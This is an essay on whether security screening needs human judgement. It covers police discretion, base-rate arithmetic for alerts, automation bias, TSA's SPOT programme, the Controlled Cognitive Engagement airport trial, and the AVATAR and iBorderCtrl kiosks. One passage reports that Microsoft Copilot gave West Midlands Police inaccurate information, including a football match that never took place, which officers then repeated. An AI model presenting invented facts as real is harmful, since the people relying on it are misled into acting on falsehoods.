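# Human judgement in security: whether machines can ask the right question at the right time

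## The claim that security needs human discretion

Police officers, border officials and private security guards spend much of the working day dealing with strangers. They choose whom to stop, what to ask, whether to search and when to let someone go. Discretion is the usual name for this freedom to choose case by case, within the law. Much of the work around those choices is screening, which means checking many people or objects, most of them harmless, to find the few that need a closer look. Cameras, scanners and language models (artificial intelligence, or AI, that reads and produces text) now do much of the screening, and some of their makers are extending them towards the choices themselves. Police leaders in Britain and much of the security industry reply that people should keep making the choices. They may well be right, but the claim is hard to test until someone says which part of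 the work needs a person, and why.

### Noticing, asking and deciding

Suppose a guard on a night shift finds a man trying the handle of a locked side door at an office building. He could be a burglar, or a cleaner whose pass has stopped working. The guard asks what he is doing there, and perhaps whom he has come to see. Then she decides whether to let him in, send him away, wait with him while she phones someone, or call the police.

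Noticing, asking and deciding are separate jobs, and a guard can do one well and another badly. She may notice a man but never speak to him, or ask a good question but ignore the answer.

Software already does much of the detection in security. *From Guards to Guardians* (2025), an article in the trade magazine *Security Management*, lists patrol robots, facial recognition at doors and video analytics that flag anomalies among the current uses. Such a system produces an alert when something matches what its owner set it to look for, but an alert is not yet a finding about a person.

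Machines have begun to question visitors as well. The Gadgeteer's *Alexa+ Enables Ring Doorbells to Greet and Respond to Visitors* (2025) describes Alexa+ Greetings, a doorbell feature that holds a conversation with whoever rings. Ring, the Amazon company that makes the doorbells, says the feature asks visitors who they are and follows the owner's instructions. Amazon says it also asks why they have come and records the answer for the owner to review. At launch, the feature worked only in English, on certain newer doorbells in the United States and Canada, according to Engadget's *Alexa+ can now answer your Ring doorbell and talk to people*.

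It is harder to tell where the decision is made. Verkada (2026), a Californian company, sells camera software that detects a person loitering and plays a series of spoken warnings. In the company's example, the software first reminds the person that the property is private, then describes his clothes and tells him to leave, and finally threatens action. It does not ask why he is there. If he stays, the system raises an alarm, which the customer can configure to sound a siren, bring in a live agent, notify a security team or dispatch the police. The cleaner with the dead pass would get three warnings, and the police might be sent. If they are, a person will have made that decision while choosing settings, before the cleaner arrived and without knowing anything about him.

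*Security Will Be Agentic* (Lasky, 2026) presents the views of Vikesh Khanna, chief technology officer of Ambient.ai, another security vendor that wants AI to move from generating alerts to reasoning about context and assessing threats.

### Discretion, judgement and decision support

In a well-known definition, Lord Scarman, the British judge who led the inquiry into the Brixton riots of April 1981, described discretion as "the art of suiting action to particular circumstances" and called it the policeman's daily task. *Understanding Police Reform*, a doctoral thesis on stop and search (Bland, 2005), gives the passage and its setting. Scarman held that the police must balance enforcing the law against keeping the peace, that the peace should come first where the two conflict, and that the balance depends on the constant use of discretion. When the House of Lords debated his report, the minister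 Lord Belstead agreed that the task required "great discretion" from each officer (Hansard, 1982).

The setting makes the definition awkward to cite as a simple endorsement of discretion. In an operation named Swamp 81, police in Brixton had used their discretion to stop 943 people in four days, and Scarman's inquiry drew a clear link between police stops and the riots.

Scarman described a skill, whereas the legal scholar Kenneth Culp Davis described something closer to a permission. In Davis's definition, an officer has discretion whenever the limits on his power leave him free to choose among courses of action or inaction. Bronitt and Stenning (2011), in *Understanding discretion in modern policing*, quote Davis and then separate discretion from interpretive judgement. An officer at a road crash uses interpretive judgement to work out from the evidence whether it was a genuine accident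 or careless driving. She uses discretion only if she concludes that there was, on the face of it, an offence, and has to choose whether to arrest the driver, test his breath or seize the car. The distinction is useful for thinking about machines, because better software can greatly improve the interpretation of a scene without affecting the choice of what to do about it.

*Should police AI have discretion?* (2025) makes a related distinction between decision support tools, which give an officer information and options, and decision-making tools, which make the choice themselves. Its author, Fraser Sampson, is a former UK Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner and a director of Facewatch, a facial recognition company. He observes that nobody had to ask which kind a police system was while software could only offer support. He also sets apart routine allocation, such as sending cars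 to incidents, which suits action to circumstance but uses no coercive power over anyone. By his test, Alexa+ Greetings is mostly a support tool, since it collects an answer for the owner. Verkada's software is a decision-making tool if the customer has set it to call the police with nobody checking.

### The argument for keeping a person

Defenders of human discretion seldom set their argument out in steps. Put in order, it runs roughly like this:

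1. Circumstances vary without limit, so nobody can write in advance a rule that fits them all.
2. The same outward sign can be innocent or guilty. A man who tries a door handle twice is a burglar on one night and a cleaner on another.
3. A question can bring in facts that no sensor holds, such as why the man is there and who can vouch for him.
4. Someone must answer for the use of force, and a machine cannot.

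Therefore a person should stand between the alert and any forcible act, free to ask and free to let go.

The argument that situations vary endlessly is at least as old as modern policing. In 1829 the Metropolitan Police told its constables that written instructions could not cover every case and that "something must be left to the intelligence and discretion of individuals". Bronitt and Stenning add more practical reasons for discretion: no legislature has managed to define exactly the conduct it wants to punish, obsolete laws stay on the books, police lack the resources to enforce every law against everyone, and strict enforcement would often be harsh. The alternative is a policy of full enforcement. Goldstein, writing about human officers in his classic article *Police discretion*, called the reasoning behind this policy cold and "somewhat mechanical", a description that would fit a computer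 better.

Sampson agrees that the variables are almost infinite, but he counts this as a reason to use AI, which can compute them at a speed and scale that nobody imagined in 1981. A short list of rules cannot handle endless variety, but a system that has learned from millions of cases may be able to, so this objection to machines has probably weakened as software has improved. It still applies to cases that resemble nothing in the data. Knightscope, which makes patrol robots, says that its own deployments uncover situations that rules and alerts alone cannot resolve. The company has a commercial reason to say so, because it has bought a firm that supplies human guards, as 404 Media reported in *The roboguard revolution is short circuiting*.

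Security Management tells a story about ambiguous signs that is much like the man at the door. At 3:42 a.m. software flags someone who keeps approaching a side entrance in the rain and retreating. An analyst reviews the video, checks the access logs, sees no attempt to enter and concludes that the person may be sheltering. The article, which a vice-president of the guard company Allied Universal co-wrote, says human insight gave the alert its meaning. That may be right, but the analyst works from the same video as the software, plus a log that software could also read. The story would be better evidence for human judgement if someone went to the door or used an intercom to ask the person a question.

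The premise about questions matters most, because more computing power cannot supply missing context. Context means facts outside the sensor's data that change what the data mean, and it often exists only in somebody's memory. For example, a camera cannot show that a supervisor forgot to renew a cleaner's pass. A doorbell can ask the cleaner about it, though, so the premise shows only that someone or something has to ask. Showing that a human must ask requires a further argument, perhaps about following up an odd answer or telling a frightened person from a lying one.

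On answering for force, Bronitt and Stenning discuss *Beaudry*, a 2007 Canadian case that shows what the law can demand. A police officer had declined to breath-test an intoxicated driver, an off-duty policeman, on the ground that the man needed a helping hand. A court convicted the officer of obstructing justice, and the Supreme Court upheld the conviction by five votes to four. The judges on both sides broadly agreed that discretion is essential to police work and that an officer must be able to show that he used it honestly, on reasonable grounds and in proportion to the seriousness of the conduct. Software cannot stand trial, and Sampson asks how a citizen would complain about a decision made partly by an AI and whether the police might blame the AI. These points support having a named person who answers for such decisions. They leave open whether that person must be at the scene, since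 a police chief could in principle answer for a machine's stops as an employer answers for faulty equipment.

### The case against relying on people

Human limits support the case for machines. People tire, and a site may have more cameras than its guards can watch. Security Management praises human insight but would leave the long hours of video to machines because the work is dull. It also gives the example of a man who loiters near different loading docks, always on a Friday afternoon and always in a different uniform. No single guard could catch this pattern, because each patrol officer would see him only once.

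Prejudice is the more serious charge against discretion. History Workshop, a site for historians' commentary, traces it in London from the watchmen of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, who stopped women they met walking after dark, to the officers of Swamp 81. Bland reports that, according to official figures from 1996 onwards, police in England and Wales consistently searched Black people at five times the rate for white people, and at six times the rate in 2003/4. Researchers have disagreed about how much of the gap is due to discrimination and how much to differences in offending or in the make-up of the population. Bowling and Phillips conclude in *Disproportionate and Discriminatory* that it indicates unlawful racial discrimination. Researchers have separately tested how often officers choose the wrong people to search, using a statistical model for comparison.

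Uneven treatment has even had official backing. Bronitt and Stenning recount that, until 2000, a single clause in the New South Wales police regulations required officers both to be strictly impartial and to show forbearance over minor offences by "respectable and law abiding citizens". Police also long regarded domestic violence as a private matter and stayed out of it. Many jurisdictions ended that by requiring officers to intervene and bring charges. This counts against the view that discretion always improves on rules, because lawmakers and police forces corrected bad judgement by taking the choice away.

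Defenders of discretion usually answer that public guidelines can limit it, so that anyone can check a decision against them. In practice, such guidelines do not fully constrain discretion. Bland watched patrols and interviewed officers in 1999 and 2000, while the Home Office was piloting a requirement to record a broader range of stops. Officers did not complete the required form for most encounters. He argues that the form also did some harm by making informal exchanges formal, drawing attention to race, and making it harder for officers to move between consent and coercion as the situation required.

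A machine would not necessarily do better. Sampson thinks AI could flag human bias across an organisation before it becomes part of the culture, but software that learns from police records also learns from the stops that biased officers made. Karanasios (2026), in *Will AI tools make better police officers?*, cites Durham Constabulary's Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which had discrimination in its data and overestimated how likely people were to reoffend.

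### Why most alerts are false alarms

The value of a human check depends heavily on the base rate, the share of people screened who really are threats. Suppose a detector screens 100,000 people, 10 of whom are threats. It catches 90% of the threats and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It therefore flags 9 threats, misses one, and raises about 1,000 false alarms among the 99,990 harmless people. Of the roughly 1,009 people flagged, about 0.9% are threats.

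Suppose someone then asks each of the 1,009 a follow-up question, which clears 95% of the innocent and keeps 90% of the guilty under suspicion.

| Stage | Threats | Harmless people | Threats as a share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who passes the detector | 10 | 99,990 | 0.01% |
| People with an alert | 9 | about 1,000 | about 0.9% |
| People still under suspicion after the question | about 8 | about 50 | about 14% |

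The mechanism is easier to see in odds. The starting odds that a person is a threat are 1 to 9,999. The detector is 90 times as likely to flag a threat as a harmless person (90% against 1%), so the odds for a flagged person are 90 times higher, about 1 to 111. A threat is 18 times as likely as a harmless person to fail the question (90% against 5%), so the odds for a flagged person who also fails the question are about 1 to 6.

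Multiplying in this way is valid only if the question adds new information. If the follow-up is a second look at the same blurred picture, whatever fooled the detector may also fool the person, and the real factor could be far below 18. The 14% figure is also not a basis for an arrest, because six in every seven of the people left are innocent. Asking the question also means releasing, on average, nearly one of the nine threats that the detector had caught.

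An operator could also reduce false alarms by raising the detector's threshold, the level of confidence at which it triggers an alert. Route Fifty's *How AI can lead to false arrests and wrongful convictions*, a commentary by two University of Virginia researchers, explains that a low threshold catches more threats but raises more false alarms, that a high one does the reverse, and that vendors or agencies set the level quietly. If a stricter setting cut the false alarms in the example from 1% to 0.1% but caught only 60% of the threats, 6 of about 106 alerts would be true, a little under 6%, and 4 threats would be missed. Asking the question gives a higher share of true alerts and misses fewer threats in this example, though with other numbers it might not.

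### A right question and a right time

The example gives "the right question" a fairly exact meaning: a question that harmless people and threats tend to answer differently. "Are you planning to steal anything?" fails because everyone says no, so the answer doesn't change the odds that someone is a threat. "Which company do you clean for, and whom can I ring there?" works much better at the side door, because a real cleaner can answer in seconds and the guard can check what he says. A question may stop working once burglars learn to expect it and prepare.

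The right time to ask is before doing anything forcible or disruptive, such as searching people, handcuffing them or making them miss a flight. If the question takes a minute, asking the 1,009 people with alerts takes about 17 hours of staff time, while asking all 100,000 would take nearly 1,700. So there is good reason to let a machine select whom to ask. Asking only after using force is the worst arrangement, because by then about 1,000 innocent people have been subjected to force that their answers could have prevented.

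### The human in the loop

Many institutions try to check machines by putting a human in the loop, meaning that a person must confirm or reject a machine's output before anyone acts on it. Karanasios calls for a "vigilant human in every AI loop". Britain's National Police Chiefs' Council has adopted a covenant under which AI should support human judgement and not replace it, and some laws impose a similar duty.

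It is hard to stay vigilant when reviewing a machine's alerts. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking, and the Route Fifty commentary describes how it develops in police work. The system produces a probability, but once an alert arrives, officers stop asking how likely the threat is and start asking what to do about it. In the invented example, an officer who confirms every alert rejects none of the about 1,000 false ones, so the results are the same as with no officer. People can also make the opposite mistake. After a hundred false alarms, someone may begin to dismiss every alert, and would be right 99% of the time while letting every threat through.

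Karanasios describes a recent failure at West Midlands Police, which decided to stop fans of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from travelling to Birmingham for a match against Aston Villa in November 2025. The force's claims about disorder at the club's earlier matches rested on inaccurate information from Microsoft Copilot, a general-purpose AI assistant. This included a game against West Ham United that never took place. Senior officers repeated the material in safety meetings and then in evidence to Members of Parliament. Any of them could have made an override, a human decision that departs from the machine's output. "When did that match take place?" would have been a right question, and they had time to ask it before the force acted.

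Karanasios suggests, based on research not yet published, that officers need to trust and mistrust an AI system's recommendations at the same time, and recommends training that gets them used to questioning the output. Such training would help only so far if an officer had only Copilot's text, because she also needed to check a fixture list to catch this error.

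## Airport interviews that test a traveller's story

Two British psychologists, Thomas Ormerod and Coral Dando, tested in working airports whether a few minutes of questioning can pick out liars. They paid people to travel under false stories and compared two kinds of interview. Agents who asked scripted questions and watched for suspicious behaviour caught fewer than 5% of the liars, while agents who had learned to test what passengers said caught 66% (*Finding a needle in a haystack*, *Journal of Experimental Psychology: General*, 2015). All the agents were human, so the trial does not compare people with machines.

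### Watching for nervous passengers

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs security checkpoints at American airports, watched for suspicious behaviour through a programme called Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT). By 2012, TSA had spent about $900 million on SPOT over six years, and about 3,000 behaviour detection officers were working at 176 airports. These figures come from *Aviation Security* (2013), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which reviews federal programmes for Congress.

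SPOT officers worked in pairs. They watched the queue, exchanged a few words with passengers and added up points for signs of stress, fear or deception. Their training covered 94 such signs, and TSA said that observing an average passenger took less than 30 seconds. Anyone who scored above a threshold got a pat-down and a bag search, during which the officers made casual conversation to find out why the passenger was behaving oddly. This took 13 minutes on average. The officers called in a police officer if the score was higher still or if they discovered something such as a forged document. SPOT therefore included questions, but officers held the longer conversation only after picking someone out for their demeanour, and during a search that a good answer might have made unnecessary.

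GAO found little evidence that demeanour gives liars away. It examined four meta-analyses (reviews that pool earlier results) covering more than 400 studies. Observers who relied on behaviour identified deception correctly 54% of the time, about the same as chance or slightly better. In one of the reviews, people with training in fields such as law enforcement did no better than anyone else. Experiments have also found that people move less when they lie, although liars are commonly expected to fidget. Hesitation may be an unreliable sign too. In the experiment behind *Jumping the gun*, a virtual guard in a simulated airport asked participants about their bags, and deceptive answers came faster than truthful ones.

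Twenty-one of the 25 officers whom GAO interviewed said that officers could interpret certain behaviours differently. Differences in officers' referral rates suggest the same. Over two years, some officers referred nobody for a search, while others referred as many as 26 passengers for every 160 hours worked. The airport where an officer worked explained more of this variation than anything else GAO measured. TSA could not supply the data to show that differences between the airports' passengers were the reason.

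In a 2011 study, the Department of Homeland Security, which oversees TSA, reported that SPOT was between 4 and 52 times more likely than random selection to identify a high-risk passenger, such as one with forged papers. GAO judged the comparison unfair. Officers knew which passengers had been chosen at random and may have searched them less carefully. Passengers chosen for their behaviour also started the search with a high score and needed only some more points before officers called the police, whereas randomly chosen passengers started at or near zero. The SPOT group would therefore probably have produced more arrests even if the behavioural signs were unrelated to risk. Most of the arrests in that group were for reasons other than forged papers or prohibited items, such as outstanding warrants or drunkenness.

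GAO also describes a 2010 study of a similar programme in another country. Passengers chosen for their behaviour were more likely to be referred by officers for further questioning than passengers chosen at random. But the difference disappeared when the researchers compared the passengers chosen for their behaviour with others who had similar physical attributes, and they attributed the original result mainly to profiling.

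Homeland Security rejected GAO's advice to limit SPOT's funding. In 2015 Congress withheld $25 million from TSA until the agency reported on its evidence. TSA cut its list of signs from 94 to 36 and cited 178 sources to support them. GAO's auditors reviewed those sources for *Aviation Security* (2017) and classed 137 as news articles, opinion pieces, presentations and screenshots of medical websites. They found valid evidence in only three sources, which covered 8 of the 36 signs. TSA's indicators included how a person swallows and how wide his eyes are open. According to GAO, TSA ended SPOT as a separate programme in fiscal year 2017 and began moving about 2,660 officers into ordinary screening. GAO noted in a later report that after ten years TSA still had no data on whether its behaviour detection worked, though this does not prove that SPOT never caught anyone dangerous.

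### From an open question to an unexpected one

Ormerod says in Inside Science's *New Airport Screening Method Catches More Than 20 Times As Many Liars* (2014) that he had watched airport screening in Britain and thought it "at best useless", and that the government invited him to develop something better.

Talking to passengers is not enough to test their stories. Ormerod and Dando's slides for a May 2015 conference include a note from a 2008 study of airport screening. An agent had stopped a young man because he thought the man might be Korean. The passenger was a Chinese student whose passport was the same colour as a Korean one. When the agent asked what his father did, the student said that he had goods and moved them around. The agent suggested "import and export", filling in the vague answer himself, and the student agreed. Ormerod and Dando concluded that agents should avoid "over-resolving"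 suspicions, which seems to mean explaining them away, and that testing the truth of an account should be an explicit goal.

Their alternative, Controlled Cognitive Engagement (CCE), has three stages. The agent first builds rapport and learns how the passenger talks when he is at ease. She then asks open questions, which commit him to a version of the facts. Finally, she asks about something he should know if that version is true but is unlikely to have prepared, and watches for a change. After three cycles, each on a different topic, she decides whether to let him continue or send him for closer screening.

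Suppose a man checking in at Heathrow for a flight to Chicago is pretending to be a chemistry teacher. The agent begins by asking about his journey to the airport. She learns almost nothing from his answer about whether he is a threat, but she hears how long his sentences are and how readily he adds detail. Next she asks him to describe his work. He has rehearsed this, and says he has taught chemistry at a school in Leeds for six years. A real teacher might say the same, so the answer is very weak evidence, but it gives her a claim to test, and he can't withdraw it without contradicting himself.

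An interviewer asks a traveller who says he teaches chemistry which experiment his pupils enjoy most and what tends to go wrong with it. A real chemistry teacher has probably told that story many times. An impostor who memorised the names of the school and its head teacher, because he expected questions about them, now has to make up an answer. If his answers were long and easy until this point and suddenly become short and general, he may be lying, and she can notice the change without knowing any chemistry. A real teacher might also stumble once because he is tired, so she moves to another topic, such as the friends he is visiting.

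The last question has to be easy for an honest person. If she had asked for the name of the street behind his hotel in Chicago, a real teacher would have failed too. *The detection of faked identity using unexpected questions and choice reaction times* describes a laboratory test in which participants who had learned a false date of birth had to work out the matching star sign, which people with a genuine date of birth already know. *Detecting false intentions using unanticipated questions* cites work by Warmelink and colleagues, who used the technique to ask people about true and invented travel plans. The two groups' answers to expected questions did not differ, but the liars gave fewer details in reply to unexpected ones.

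An algorithm helps CCE agents come up with different questions for each passenger, according to Inside Science. So in the trial's successful method, a person listened and decided, but with some help from software and within a fixed procedure.

### The trial and its result

American rules already required a short interview for passengers flying to the United States from abroad on American carriers, so the researchers could change the interview without adding a checkpoint. They randomly assigned 79 of 162 agents at major European airports to learn CCE through a week in the classroom and a week on the job. All but two passed. The other 83 agents kept using the standard interview. The trial lasted eight months, and interviews under either method averaged about three minutes, according to Bower in *Right questions could help spot devious air passengers*.

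The researchers then sent 204 mock passengers through security. Each had a valid ticket, a record in the airline's database, a false story and a week to prepare it. Dando writes in The Conversation that they received £60 each and would get another £60 if they fooled the agents. There was only one mock passenger for every 1,000 genuine ones, so an agent had no particular reason to expect a liar.

Ormerod and Dando describe the trial as double-blind, which normally means that neither side knows who is in which group. The agents did not know which passengers were lying for money, but they did know which interview they had learned, and only the CCE group had just had two weeks of training and attention. Some of the CCE group's success could therefore have come from fresh motivation. But according to the slides, the detection rate for CCE was 63.4% in January and 74.1% in June, so any early enthusiasm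 does not seem to have worn off.

Agents using CCE apparently did not catch more liars simply by flagging more people. Bower reports that agents judged a fraction of 1% of genuine passengers to be deceptive, whichever interview they used, and that the rate had been similarly low in the six months before the trial. Nobody knows how many of the flagged passengers really were lying, so this rate is an upper limit on false alarms. If it was 0.5%, either method would produce at most about 100 false alarms among 20,000 genuine passengers. Among 20 mock passengers travelling with them, CCE would catch about 13 and the standard interview at most 1.

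Published accounts of the trial disagree on several details. Bower counts seven airports, while a press release from the University of Wolverhampton (2014) and the University of Westminster's *Making airports safer and kinder* give eight. The abstract of the original paper gives no number. Dando's article gives 97 trained officers, while Bower and Inside Science give 79. Most accounts put CCE's detection rate at 66%, but the University of Westminster puts it at 72%. For the standard interview, some give 3% and others "less than 5%". Bower reports that agents using the standard interview stopped only 10 mock passengers, which is 4.9% of 204. That matches "less than 5%" if all 204 went through both interviews, and Dando's article can be read that way. None of these discrepancies comes close to closing the gap in detection rates between the two methods.

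Recordings of interviews with ordinary passengers at Heathrow suggest why the gap was so wide. *Aviation security by consent using the Controlled Cognitive Engagement (CCE) alternative screening* (Dando and Ormerod, 2020) compared 60 interviews of each kind.

| Average per interview | CCE | Standard interview |
|---|---|---|
| Questions the agent asked | 10 | 27 |
| Words the passenger spoke | 203 | 26 |
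| Separate items of information the passenger gave | 18 | 1 |

In the standard interview, the agent asked more than twice as many questions but learned almost nothing. Most questions needed only a yes or no, and some frequent flyers answered before the agent had finished asking. Even a perceptive agent has little of a story to test after hearing only 26 words.

Agents were randomly assigned to learn CCE, so a natural talent for reading people is unlikely to explain the difference. Agents did badly when they had to look for signs of nervousness, but well when they had to check a story. This supports a narrower claim than that security needs human discretion, because CCE agents could choose their questions but had to work through set stages and had a definite thing to look for.

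### Whether it would catch a real attacker

Mark Frank, a psychologist at the University at Buffalo, told Bower that the mock passengers knew they were in no danger of arrest or public shame. They may therefore have shown fewer signs of nerves than a real smuggler, which would have put the standard interview at an unfair disadvantage. This is a fair objection to the size of the gap, although the research that GAO reviewed gives little reason to think that nervousness would have identified many more of the mock passengers. Frank also pointed out that audio recordings cannot show whether an agent using CCE noticed something in a passenger's face. Watching for changes in behaviour is part of CCE, so the trial cannot show how much of the method's effect came from the questions alone.

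A bigger difficulty is that CCE detects false stories, and an attacker may not need one. Someone who really does teach chemistry in Leeds and is visiting friends in Chicago could answer every question about his life truthfully while carrying a bomb. Plenty of harmless people also lie to strangers, about an affair or a job they have lost. Dando and Ormerod treat a deceptive passenger as a security threat, but the trial tested only for deception. Questions about plans might help to expose a truthful attacker, because he has to hide what he intends to do, and laboratory work on travel plans gives this some support. However, the 204 mock passengers had false backgrounds, so the trial did not test this.

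Attackers would also prepare. *Advancing Lie Detection by Inducing Cognitive Load on Liars* warns that countermeasures follow every new method of lie detection, and that rehearsal is the most likely one here. Encouragingly, Inside Science reports that agents using CCE repeatedly caught the mock passengers who had more than one attempt. But those passengers were earning £60 or £120, whereas a group planning an attack could spend months on a story, or recruit someone whose story was mostly true.

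The trial's figures look almost too good beside laboratory results. *The detection of faked identity using unexpected questions and mouse dynamics* reports an experiment by Lancaster and colleagues in which comparing answers to expected and unexpected questions correctly classified 83% of liars and 78% of truth-tellers. The other 22% of truth-tellers were mistaken for liars, compared with less than 1% of genuine passengers in the airports. In the trial, a liar facing a CCE agent was more than 66 times as likely as a genuine passenger to be flagged, while the equivalent ratio in the laboratory was less than four (83% against 22%).

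Repetition could account for much of this. Suppose each of CCE's three cycles were as good as the laboratory test, and an agent flagged only passengers who failed all three. She would catch 0.83 × 0.83 × 0.83, or about 57% of liars, and wrongly flag 0.22 × 0.22 × 0.22, or about 1% of honest people, which is close to what the trial found. The calculation assumes that failing one topic has no bearing on failing the next. That is too generous, because a shy or confused traveller may stumble on all of them. There is also no sign that agents followed such a rule. But the calculation does show that agents could get this result without being unusually good at spotting lies.

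Outside experts disagreed about whether airports should adopt CCE yet. Tim Levine, who studies deception, told Inside Science that the results were "jaw-dropping" if taken at face value, though he wondered whether honest passengers found the interviews as easy as the researchers believed. He wanted airports to start using the method at once and keep measuring how it performed. Judee Burgoon of the University of Arizona, who develops automated devices for detecting subtle cues, wanted more validation first. Levine's advice seems reasonable where an interview is already compulsory and a false alarm leads only to closer screening. The method would be riskier if police used it to decide whom to arrest.

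Validation should come from people with no stake in the result, but all the airport figures for CCE come from one team. Ormerod and Dando designed the method, ran the trial and market the method through a company, Controlled Cognitive Engagement Ltd. Dando has since trained staff for Emirates in Dubai and for several American agencies. The result may still be right, and it appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. In 2020 the pair were still citing the original trial as their evidence that CCE works. Dando's publication list at the University of Westminster runs into 2026 and includes many later studies of interviewing, but no title that suggests a second airport trial.

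### What passengers thought, and what it costs

Passengers enjoyed CCE more than the standard interview, although its questions about their lives could easily have annoyed them. For their 2020 study, Dando and Ormerod surveyed the 120 Heathrow passengers whose interviews they had recorded, straight after each interview. Those given CCE rated it 4.5 for enjoyment on a five-point scale, against 3.1 from those given the standard interview. The CCE group was also more willing to recommend the airline (8.6 against 6.2 out of ten). The two groups did not differ significantly in how acceptable they found the procedure or how happy they were to share personal information.

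One CCE passenger objected to questions about his history, saying it was "not your business", and another was unsure whether the conversation had been a security check at all. A passenger who had the standard interview complained, "I could have been lying and how would he know".

The survey probably makes both methods look better than they are. A researcher stood beside passengers who had yet to go through the baggage search, asked them the questions aloud, and then had them sign the form, although the answers were supposed to be anonymous. The sample was also too small to show whether CCE was harder for groups such as nervous travellers or people with little English, who are the honest passengers most likely to struggle with an unexpected question.

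The study's claim that CCE takes no longer than the standard interview is also uncertain. CCE interviews lasted 3.12 minutes on average, about a quarter longer than the 2.45 minutes for standard ones. Dando and Ormerod call the difference statistically insignificant, but their accepted manuscript reports an F statistic of 108.3 with a p-value of .849. Those two figures cannot go together in a sample of this size, so one of them must be a mistake.

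Training is cheaper than it sounds. Two weeks of it for all 3,000 of TSA's behaviour detection officers would have cost about $8 million in pay and benefits, when TSA was spending about $200 million a year on SPOT. This estimate uses GAO's average of $66,310 a year for the lowest-paid grade of officer. Still, Ormerod says that airports like the suspicious-signs method partly because it is cheap to teach, according to the University of Sussex, where he works.

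The interviews themselves would cost far more. Dando and Ormerod suggest that CCE could sort all passengers by risk at check-in, so that those who pass get lighter checks later. About 650 million people a year went through the SPOT airports in 2011 and 2012. Interviewing each of them for three minutes would take 32.5 million hours a year, the work of roughly 18,000 full-time agents, six times as many as SPOT employed. Lighter checks might save some of that time, but interviewing everyone looks practical only on routes where an interview is already compulsory.

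An obvious way to save time is to let a machine ask the questions. In their 2015 slides, Ormerod and Dando accepted that computers already processed faces and documents better than people and might reduce bias. But they doubted that machines could conduct the interviews, because no single sign of deception is reliable, the technology of the time could not detect a change in behaviour, and someone has to challenge a liar in conversation. Software could not hold much of a conversation in 2015, so they had little reason to ask whether the challenge had to come from a person.

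## Border kiosks and language models that ask the questions

When Ormerod and Dando doubted in 2015 that a machine could interview travellers, engineers had already built kiosks that attempted it. The kiosks read out scripted questions and scored how travellers replied, with little or no analysis of what they said. Today's language models can base the next question on the traveller's last answer, which removes one of the old objections. They still have to choose a useful question, ask it early enough and cope with someone who may be lying.

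### AVATAR, from question to risk score

AVATAR (Automated Virtual Agent for Truth Assessment in Real-Time) is a kiosk developed at the University of Arizona. A talking face on a screen asks questions, sensors record how the traveller responds, and software converts the recordings into a score.

Elkins, Derrick and Gariup (2012), in *The Voice and Eye Gaze Behavior of an Imposter*, tested an early version of the kiosk on 37 border guards, who played travellers and carried specially made visas. Four, chosen because they were confident they could lie undetected, played imposters whose visas had a false date of birth. The kiosk scanned each visa and asked seven fixed questions, starting with the traveller's name. Towards the end, it showed travellers their visas on the screen, asked whether the details were correct, and tracked their eyes as they looked.

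The score was based on voice quality, meaning how clear or rough the person's voice sounded compared with their first answer, and on how long they looked at the date of birth. The imposters' voices became rougher during the interview than the others' did, and on average they looked at the date about twice as long. A simple rule that combined the two measurements caught all four imposters and wrongly flagged two other people. Elkins and colleagues report its accuracy as 94.47%.

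That is weaker evidence than it sounds. Calling everybody innocent would have been right for 33 of the 37 guards, or 89%. A detector that catches only half of all imposters would still catch four out of four one time in sixteen. The researchers also chose the two useful measurements out of eight using the same people on whom they reported the accuracy, and they report no test on anyone else. The imposters had been told the day before to note that the date was false, which may have drawn their eyes to it. The kiosk never made them use the date, for example by asking for the matching star sign, as in the laboratory test of faked identities. That question would have probed the same lie without an eye tracker.

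Researchers then took the kiosk to Nogales, Arizona, to interview applicants for SENTRI, a programme that gives pre-approved travellers a faster lane across the Mexican border. In *Field Tests of an AVATAR Interviewing System for Trusted Traveler Applicants*, Nunamaker, Golob and colleagues report 258 interviews in two tests, one in the winter of 2011–12 and one in August 2012. The researchers reworded the officers' standard questions as yes-or-no questions, such as "Have you ever used any other names?"

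The scoring used only the voice this time. For each answer, the software compared several vocal features with the applicant's own normal values, so that general nervousness would not count against him. The answer appeared on an officer's tablet in green if no feature was unusual, in an intermediate colour if one was, and in red if several were. The officer could then ask the applicant about the flagged answers.

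Nunamaker and colleagues did not check whether the colours were related to lying, and left accuracy to later studies. Their counts do show how much work the flags would have created. The software flagged about 33% of answers in the first test and 39% in the second, or about five per applicant. In one interview it flagged 16 of 21 answers. These applicants had already passed checks against criminal, customs and terrorist databases, and officers rarely rejected anyone at interview, so nearly all the flags were probably false alarms.

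The officers were supposed to make the judgement, but many hardly used the kiosk's results. According to the field notes, some did not know the tablet application existed. Others interviewed applicants before sending them to the kiosk, so its flags could not guide their questions. One officer thought "voice quality" measured how well the microphone had picked up the answer.

The kiosk left Nogales because the office had no room for it. In December 2013 it went to Bucharest airport for a trial with Frontex, the EU's border agency, according to the University of Arizona's *BORDERS' Avatar on Duty in Bucharest Airport* (2013). Canada's border agency tried it in 2016. The developers claimed a success rate of 60 to 75%, according to the campaign group Privacy International's *US finds border AI kiosk system too slow for operational use*. That is well below the figure from the 37 guards, and the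 American authorities found the kiosk too slow to use. By 2016 Elkins had moved the research to San Diego State University and was suggesting further uses in police work and job interviews, according to SDSU's *The Lie-Detecting Security Kiosk of the Future* (2016).

### iBorderCtrl and the traveller's face

iBorderCtrl was a research project, paid for by the European Union, that aimed to speed up checks on non-EU travellers at land borders. They would answer an animated border guard through a webcam before setting out, and software would score their faces for deception. O'Shea, Crockett and colleagues (2018), in *Intelligent Deception Detection through Machine Based Interviewing*, describe how the scoring worked:

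1. The guard on the screen asks one of 13 fixed questions, such as "What is in your case?"
2. The software divides the film of the reply into one-second pieces and codes 38 features of each, including the angle of the face and whether an eye is half closed.
3. A neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, gives each second a score between −1 (truthful) and +1 (deceptive).
4. The score for the question is the average over all its usable seconds. Above +0.05 the software calls the answer deceptive, below −0.05 truthful, and anything between is "unknown".

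For example, a reply that lasts four seconds and scores 0.4, −0.2, 0.3 and −0.1 has an average of 0.1, so the software classifies it as deceptive. The calculation doesn't use the words of the reply, so a traveller who calmly answered "heroin" to the question about his case could score as truthful.

O'Shea and colleagues tested the system on 32 people. Fifteen packed an ordinary suitcase and answered truthfully. The other 17 had false identities and a forbidden item in the case, such as soap powder standing in for drugs. The guard was a still picture, and a hidden person clicked through the questions, so the experiment tested the scoring but not an automatic interview.

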